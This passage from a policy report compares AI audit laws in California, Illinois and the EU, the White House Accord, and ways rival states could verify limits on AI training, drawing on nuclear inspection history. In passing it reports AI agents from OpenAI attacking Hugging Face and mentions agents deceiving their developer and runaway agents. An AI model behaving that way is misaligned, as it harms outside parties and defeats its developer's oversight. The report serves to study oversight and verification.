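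Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and a developer that does will decide by contract what the IVO may see. The office of the bill's author, Sen. McNerney, calls the system voluntary. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that might affect its independence, but it does not have to report its findings. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

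This could still be useful. A hospital buying an AI system could consider only systems that a designated IVO had examined, without having to investigate the IVO's qualifications itself. The law will have more effect if large customers, insurers or state purchasing officials start to require such examinations.

From January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to join a public register before they sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes the rules for registered auditors. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a material part in the subject of the audit. Individuals may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. The final law omits an earlier version's ban on auditors accepting a job there for a year afterwards.

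Registration is much weaker than a licence. An auditor submits a description of its services, its procedures and any qualifications, and the agency publishes them with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. The agency can investigate when someone reports misconduct, and can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

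AB 1405 requires the auditor to report any material gaps in the evidence to the company. This information would be among the most useful to outsiders, but the law does not require anyone to publish the report.

### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

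Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rules to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's requirements on the framework and on safety disclosures.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, which the state does not license. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier AI safety. Its payment may not depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so a court may have to decide whether a firm has one if it helps sell the developer's products, as Accenture does for Anthropic.

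The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing the information they protect.

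State officials are entitled only to the redacted report. If they suspect that a developer has hidden a damaging passage by calling it a trade secret, they may need an investigation or a lawsuit to find out. The duty to publish starts when the developer receives the report, so a developer could dismiss an auditor before the audit was finished and hire another without publishing what the first had found.

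Another limit is that the audit checks compliance and does not have to judge the framework's quality. A developer can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" pausing, and many published frameworks are worded that loosely. But the same part of the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Read literally, the Act requires the auditor to check compliance with that ban too. This check could be the most valuable part of the audit if auditors take it seriously.

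Only the attorney general can sue for penalties over the audit and safety rules, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to follow one's own framework counts as a violation, so a published safety promise is legally enforceable. The state's emergency management agency can separately fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement of its ownership and contacts, or for leaving false information in it.

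Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so under this law OpenAI might have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the federal bill, loss of control would count whether or not anyone was hurt.

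### One developer in two states

Marlow, a hypothetical AI developer, earns $2 billion a year and does business in both states. Its published framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before staff start using it. In 2029, its staff use a new model for six weeks before anyone runs the test. The test is also too easy, so a dangerous model would probably pass it.

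In Illinois, an auditor compares the dates in Marlow's records and finds the six-week gap. She must describe it in her report, explain why it happened and recommend improvements. Anyone can then read on Marlow's website that the company broke its promise, and how the auditor found out. Marlow may redact what its staff were using the model for, but should say that it has done so and why.

She may not learn that the test was too easy. Marlow eventually ran the test it had promised, so an auditor could check compliance without asking whether the test would catch a dangerous model. If the attorney general sues over the delay, the maximum penalty for a first violation is about what Marlow earns in four and a half hours, and the bad publicity would probably cost it more.

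Marlow could have avoided the violation by changing its framework before the staff started using the model. It would then have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would at least have known that the promise had changed, which companies have not always made clear.

In California, an earlier state law requires Marlow to publish a framework, but SB 813 and AB 1405 do not require Marlow to hire anyone to check it. If Marlow hires an IVO anyway, the IVO may well notice that the test is too easy, since its job is to assess risk. The IVO would tell Marlow, which could then improve the test and keep the report private.

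A resident of Los Angeles could look up the auditor's registration, its stated methods and any certifications it holds. These would help her judge the auditor's quality, but she would learn nothing about Marlow's test. If Marlow published a favourable report, she would not know whether it had commissioned other reports, because IVOs do not have to name their clients in their annual reports. She would learn more from the Illinois report, which Marlow has to put on its website.

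### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU. Companies can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. In its safety chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough and when the company has looked for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one.

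The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company little reason to help new ones become established. The company also chooses its evaluator. It must send its full safety report to the Commission's AI Office, but the public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The European public may therefore see less than the public in Illinois, although European officials see more than Illinois officials do.

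Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to investigate and enforce the Act's rules for these models itself. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the company to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with Marlow's revenue, the maximum fine would be $60 million, or 60 times the Illinois penalty for a first violation. These powers come from the Act, so they also apply to companies that never signed the Code.

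### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, use an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the work, according to the Associated Press. The accord is not legally binding, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

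A company that broke the accord by hiring a friendly auditor, or none, would face no penalty under it. No court can order the company to let an auditor in, and competitors that kept the accord have no claim against it. If a state found out that a company had falsely claimed in public to have kept the accord, it might sue the company for misleading the public, as California has sued OpenAI over other statements.

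The accord may still have some influence, since it gives companies a standard to point to, as OpenAI did with its November agreements. But the standard is so loose that it is easy to meet.

| | Who authorises the verifier | Who chooses and pays | Access | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | State agency designates IVOs and registers auditors | The developer, if it wants one | Whatever the contract allows | Verifiers' details, not their findings | No set consequence; the audit may matter in court |
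| Illinois | Nobody; the law sets qualifications | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary | Redacted annual report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| European Union | The Commission for its own experts; nobody for companies' evaluators | The company, or the Commission in its own investigations | Set by the company; the Commission can compel it | Summaries, where needed | Fines up to 3% of turnover; limits on the model |
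| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Under Secretary of Commerce licenses IVOs | The developer hires; regulations would cover conflicts of interest | Unredacted records, systems and staff | Redacted report at least every six months | Corrective advice; suspension if the risk is imminent |
| White House Accord | Nobody | The company | Whatever the company allows | Whatever the company publishes | Nothing enforceable |

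### Certifying outcomes

All of these systems except the federal bill mainly check whether a developer followed certain procedures. Outcome-based certification would depend on whether its models are safe enough in practice. A developer could reach the required level by an unusual method and still be certified, but completing every form would not be enough if its model was dangerous. This approach is attractive because developers can easily follow procedures without achieving much.

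Certification works best where failures are common enough to count. A certifier could test a medical transcription service on 3,000 recordings, and if none contained a dangerous error, she could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a thousand. She cannot run the same test for catastrophic risks, such as someone using a model to start a pandemic. She would have to certify a proxy, such as how many hours an expert needs to break the safeguards, and then argue that the world is safe enough at that figure. A developer could also learn to do well on the proxy without becoming safer, as the schools O'Neill describes did with exam results.

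The certificate would need to lapse when the model changed. The federal bill does not provide for certificates, but it sensibly requires an IVO to report within seven days if it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

The bill's definition of "acceptable" is harder to defend. An IVO would have to judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh what remains. Suppose a model would speed up drug research enough to save 20,000 lives a year, but has a one in a thousand chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that kills ten million people. That is an expected 10,000 deaths a year, so the model would pass on a simple count. Many voters would still reject it, with good reason, because the people who die in the pandemic may not be the people the drugs would have saved.

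Congress could set maximum probabilities for particular kinds of disaster, or require the Under Secretary to set them in public. The IVO would then report whether its own estimate was above or below the limit, and how uncertain that estimate was. Legislators may prefer vaguer wording, because a number would force them to say openly how much risk of a pandemic they would accept.

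## Verification between rival states

A law passed in Illinois or Brussels does not give inspectors access to a data centre that a foreign government runs in secret. If the United States and China agreed to limit how they develop AI, each would have to check for itself whether the other was complying. Governments have faced this problem since the first nuclear weapons, and they settled on a standard of verification well short of certainty.

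According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty verifiable if it could detect "militarily significant violations in time to respond". Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, defined the deadline more exactly, saying that monitoring must catch cheating before the cheater gains a strategic advantage (paraphrased in Carnegie Endowment, 2020). Negotiators therefore need to know how large a violation must be to matter and how quickly a cheater could exploit it.

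How much verification states demand depends on the weapon. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states spent decades working out how to verify a ban on chemical weapons before agreeing to one. They accepted a ban on biological weapons with no verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Few governments are likely to be as unconcerned about secret violations of an agreement on advanced AI.

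The standard also has critics. During the Cold War, the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* attacked the assumption that the ability to observe an activity was much the same as the ability to detect cheating. The distinction matters for AI because a satellite can photograph a data centre without revealing what its chips are computing.

### The IAEA's quantities and deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Its deadlines for detecting a diversion depend on how much work the material would still need before it could be used in a bomb.

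| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Traditional detection deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

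These figures are compromises. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and a state could shape plutonium metal into bomb parts in less than two weeks, so it could finish between monthly inspections.

Each state declares its material and keeps accounts. Inspectors count fuel rods, weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. They then do a sum:

unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

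At a small site, the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be close to zero. But if a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at large plants therefore also need to monitor what happens between measurements.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists in other buildings on the same site were developing a way to enrich uranium, and Iraq was building production plants that it never declared. The inspectors missed the programme because their job was to check declared material at agreed points. Western intelligence agencies, which had no such restriction, also failed to grasp its scale.

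After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel and make a bomb before the inspectors could stop it. The Gulf War ended the effort. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq, and they uncovered the programme.

The IAEA's members responded with several reforms. In 1992 its board reaffirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites. The agency began swabbing surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium and plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. It also began using satellite images and tips from national intelligence agencies. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement, binds only the states that accept it. It requires them to report on activities such as making centrifuge parts and to let inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

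These wider powers were tested in Iraq before the 2003 war. In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. IAEA inspectors returned in November. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme after 218 inspections at 141 sites. He added that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, and that some aluminium tubes cited as centrifuge parts were probably for rockets. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

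National intelligence thus missed most of a real programme before 1991 and reported a non-existent one in 2002. The inspectors were also wrong while they could see only declared material, but they were right once they could go almost anywhere. Two episodes in one country are too few to show how often either kind of verifier errs, but they suggest that the right to visit undeclared sites makes a large difference.

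The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, separates the technical question of whether anyone can detect a violation from the political questions of who decides that one has occurred and how to respond. Weapons inspectors in Iraq had a good answer to the technical question in 2003, but it did not prevent the war.

### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil each revealed a secret uranium enrichment programme. Their presidents toured each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two governments created a joint agency, ABACC, to inspect both countries. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects and draws its own conclusions, which guards against the two countries agreeing to overlook something.

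Brazil put up panels at Resende to keep the design of its centrifuges a commercial secret. In 2004 the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let inspectors follow the uranium through the pipes without a full view of the machines.

The two countries were an easier case than the United States and China would be, because they were already on better terms and neither had nuclear weapons to give up. Their agency is still evidence that former rivals can keep mutual inspections going for decades.

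### A forbidden training run, measured in chips

Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10^26 operations, a figure the US government adopted in 2023 as a threshold for reporting and has since dropped. A state wants to break the limit within 90 days. If each of its chips manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, it needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips

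Those chips would work for about 2.9 million chip-days in total. The state could use more chips for less time, or fewer for longer.

| Chips working together | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 320,000 | 9 days |
| 32,000 | 90 days |
| 5,000 | About 19 months |
| 128 | About 62 years |

The IAEA sets its deadlines according to the material, and an AI inspectorate would have to set its own according to the number of chips. A site with 320,000 chips could complete the training run between two monthly visits, so inspectors would have to monitor it continuously. For an isolated site with 5,000 chips, a visit every few months could be enough. But if developers learn to train one model across many sites, seven such sites could together complete the run in under three months.

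Inspectors also have to leave time for a response. If governments need 30 days to demand an explanation and act on the answer, inspectors watching the 90-day run must report it by day 60. If each visit has an independent 50% chance of detecting the run, inspectors would have a 75% chance of catching it in time with monthly visits and a more than 99% chance with weekly ones. Even day 60 may be too late, because the cheating state would have done two-thirds of the training by then and could copy the unfinished model and resume elsewhere.

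A state could most easily hide the forbidden run among legitimate work. A state with a million declared chips has 90 million chip-days in 90 days, and the run would take only 3.2% of them. Power readings with a 3% error would leave 2.7 million chip-days unexplained, nearly enough for the whole run. Inspectors of large plutonium plants have the same problem, because a small percentage of a large total can be a significant amount.

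Moving chips out of the building is riskier for the cheater. If 32,000 of the million chips were gone, inspectors who checked 93 serial numbers at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing.

### Registries, sealed chips and slow cables

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how two governments could verify each other's compliance with an agreement on AI development. Scher and Thiergart wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and it appeared again in June 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), governments would need to know where the chips are, how people are using them, and what the resulting models can do.

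In the report, Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also assume that a cheating state would spend billions of dollars on evading the rules. They therefore want measures that make cheating much more expensive or much slower, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long.

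Governments could start locating chips immediately with registries and inspections. Each state would register its data centres and chips, and inspectors would count a random sample and install cameras. In a more advanced version, chips would answer signals from servers around the world, and the response times would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. This would avoid many inspections, but a spy agency that extracted a chip's secret key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think secure versions are at least two years away.

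A quicker option might be to seal each existing chip in a tamper-proof case with a small security processor that would disable the chip if anyone interfered with it. Engineers might need one or two years to develop the device and another year to manufacture and install it. Each government would still have to confirm that the other had not built in a back door.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One method, repeating a random sample of the logged work, needs a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors might allow fast cables within a group of 128 chips but only slow ones out of it. The group could still answer customers' questions, because text takes up little space, but the slow cables could not carry the much larger volume of data that groups must exchange to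 train a big model together. A single group would take about 62 years to finish the training run in the example, about 250 times as long as planned. The limit would also slow legitimate training, so it suits data centres that mainly serve customers.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it soon, but that most of the mechanisms require years of research first. Physical access can often make up for missing technology. This is encouraging only if governments would grant that access, and their report assumes they would.

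### Five kinds of agreement

Harack and colleagues, in a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, are more cautious about politics. They assume that states will use AI for secret work, that treaties may have to cover even that work, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres. They then assess five types of agreement.

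| Family | Example | Verifiable now (2025)? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what a state knows about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | A joint international project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting dangerous computations and responding | No | Maybe |
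| Regulate | Rules for computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Pooled projects do well because their members work in a shared institution and can see what happens to the resources. Knowledge sharing is harder to verify than the table suggests, because the recipient can rarely show that the sender held nothing back.

For rules about computation, the report favours devices on the network cables over new features inside the AI chips, which would take years to spread. Engineers might build and install the network devices after several months of focused work, using older factories that both sides could inspect. Checking the declared work would still require a neutral data centre.

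The conclusion about data centres is plausible, but the five years start when governments begin funding serious work, not when the report was published. The two reports largely agree on what is possible today. Inspectors could count declared chips, but they could not reliably determine what a determined rival was doing with them.

### Spying, hidden chips and better algorithms

Governments know that inspectors can be spies. In early nuclear talks, the Soviet Union regarded attempts to verify military activities before disarmament as "tantamount to espionage", according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him, according to Harack and colleagues. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the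 inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq. Saddam's obstruction was therefore weak evidence that he was hiding weapons, since he had a reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not he had any.

Inspectors in a data centre could learn where an army keeps its computers and how a company trains its models. This risk rules out some inspection designs, but not all of them. Governments could reduce it by keeping AI chips away from other military equipment and by letting inspectors see only the results of agreed tests. They could also exempt military sites, but this would be safe only if those sites held too few chips to train a forbidden model.

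Better algorithms are a more lasting problem, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 10,700 next year and 1,200 after three years. Negotiators could lower the legal limit every year, but inspectors would then have to watch many more sites and more harmless projects. A limit on computing power can therefore help for a while, perhaps several years, but is unlikely to work indefinitely.

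Hidden chips are a risk from the start. Harack and colleagues put the number of cutting-edge AI chips in 2025 at a few million. If inspectors found 97% of three million, the missing 90,000 would be nearly three times the 32,000 that the example requires. Searching for secret buildings may not help much. Scher and Thiergart think it might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but the example needs fewer. With cooling, 32,000 chips might draw 45 megawatts, which would stand out in a desert but not beside an aluminium smelter.

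One proposal for verifying an AI agreement between rival states is to track chips from the factory. This is easier because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, and the machines those plants need are also rare. Tracking would help a lot with chips made after the agreement begins. For older chips, governments would have to rely on sales records, informers and intelligence, so it matters that tracking starts early.

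AI is harder to monitor than uranium in several ways. Uranium leaves traces that a swab can pick up. Stolen uranium is also missing from the stockpile, whereas anyone can copy a trained model and leave the original in place. Enriching uranium to weapons grade takes weeks or months, but the owner of a declared data centre can start a forbidden run by loading different software. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector without special tools can learn almost nothing about what a computer is computing by standing next to it.

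Like uranium, chips are physical objects that are hard to make and possible to count. Inspectors can therefore treat chips as the material to monitor, provided they act before training ends. After that, the only thing left to seize may be the file containing the trained model, and the state may have several copies.

### One inspectorate, joint teams or national intelligence

Governments could assign verification to a single international inspectorate, inspect each other, or monitor each other from outside. The 2024 paper *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts its methods by access, into those that require little or no cooperation from the suspected state and those that need its permission.

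| | Main strength | Main weakness | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single inspectorate | Serves states that cannot afford their own inspectors | Slow to set up; its members must trust it with secrets | IAEA |
| Inspection by rivals | Each side sees the evidence for itself | Easily broken off; smaller states may learn little | ABACC; the 1987 missile treaty |
| National intelligence | Needs no permission and can find undeclared sites | Sees little of what chips compute; others may not believe it | Spy satellites |

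The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is the closest precedent for an AI treaty between Washington and Beijing, because the countries that signed it were enemies. It banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles and let each side station inspectors on the other's soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). The inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the two sides had destroyed the missiles. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that ending them left the treaty vulnerable to violation, and the United States later accused Russia of cheating and withdrew. An AI treaty would need inspections for as long as its limits lasted, because a state could build a new data centre and would still know how to train models.

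For an agreement between two powers, mutual inspection looks best, with national intelligence used to check for undeclared sites. Intelligence alone would probably fail, because the training run most worth hiding would take place inside a known building. If dozens of countries acquired enough chips to matter, mutual inspection would become unmanageable and a single inspectorate would make more sense. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers which IAEA tools such a body could borrow.

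### The request for tools and the talks between Washington and Beijing

In July 2026, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for government support for "tools that help humanity deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodo repeats this request in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* and argues that such tools would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. A government could support developing these tools even if it had not decided to use them. Verification hardware may take a long time to develop, so a government that waited for a crisis before funding it would have little more than chip counts to rely on in negotiations.

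AI talks between the United States and China have moved slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) recounts a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American limits on chip exports. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. That November, the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration took little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

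In September, President Trump and President Xi agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

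The public accounts of these promises describe no way to check them. The promise about military decisions would be among the hardest to verify, as the Oxford table suggests. A camera in a command post could show an officer approving a strike, but not whether she understood the AI's recommendation or had only ten seconds to read it.

The incident channel is more practical because a state that receives a warning about a runaway agent can look for traces of it in its own networks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Neither government can warn the other about an incident that its companies have not noticed, and OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A lack of warnings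 would also be weak evidence that no incidents had occurred. Harack and colleagues point out that states have failed to report consistently to the World Health Organization during health emergencies, despite rules requiring them to.

Competition over chips makes a fuller agreement harder. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The limits could make verification easier at first by leaving fewer chips in China to count. But Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy and were trying to develop their own. A registry based on American sales records would miss Chinese-made chips.

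A global inspectorate looks unlikely for now. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, while EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, in Shenzhen, opposed global regulation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

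If he is right, the two governments might still be able to run a trial. Each could let the other's inspectors count the chips at one commercial data centre, chosen because it does no military work, and return without warning a few months later. This would need no new hardware and reveal few secrets. Both sides would learn how long it takes inspectors to gain access, which they would need to know before setting a deadline, though the trial would not detect a forbidden training run.
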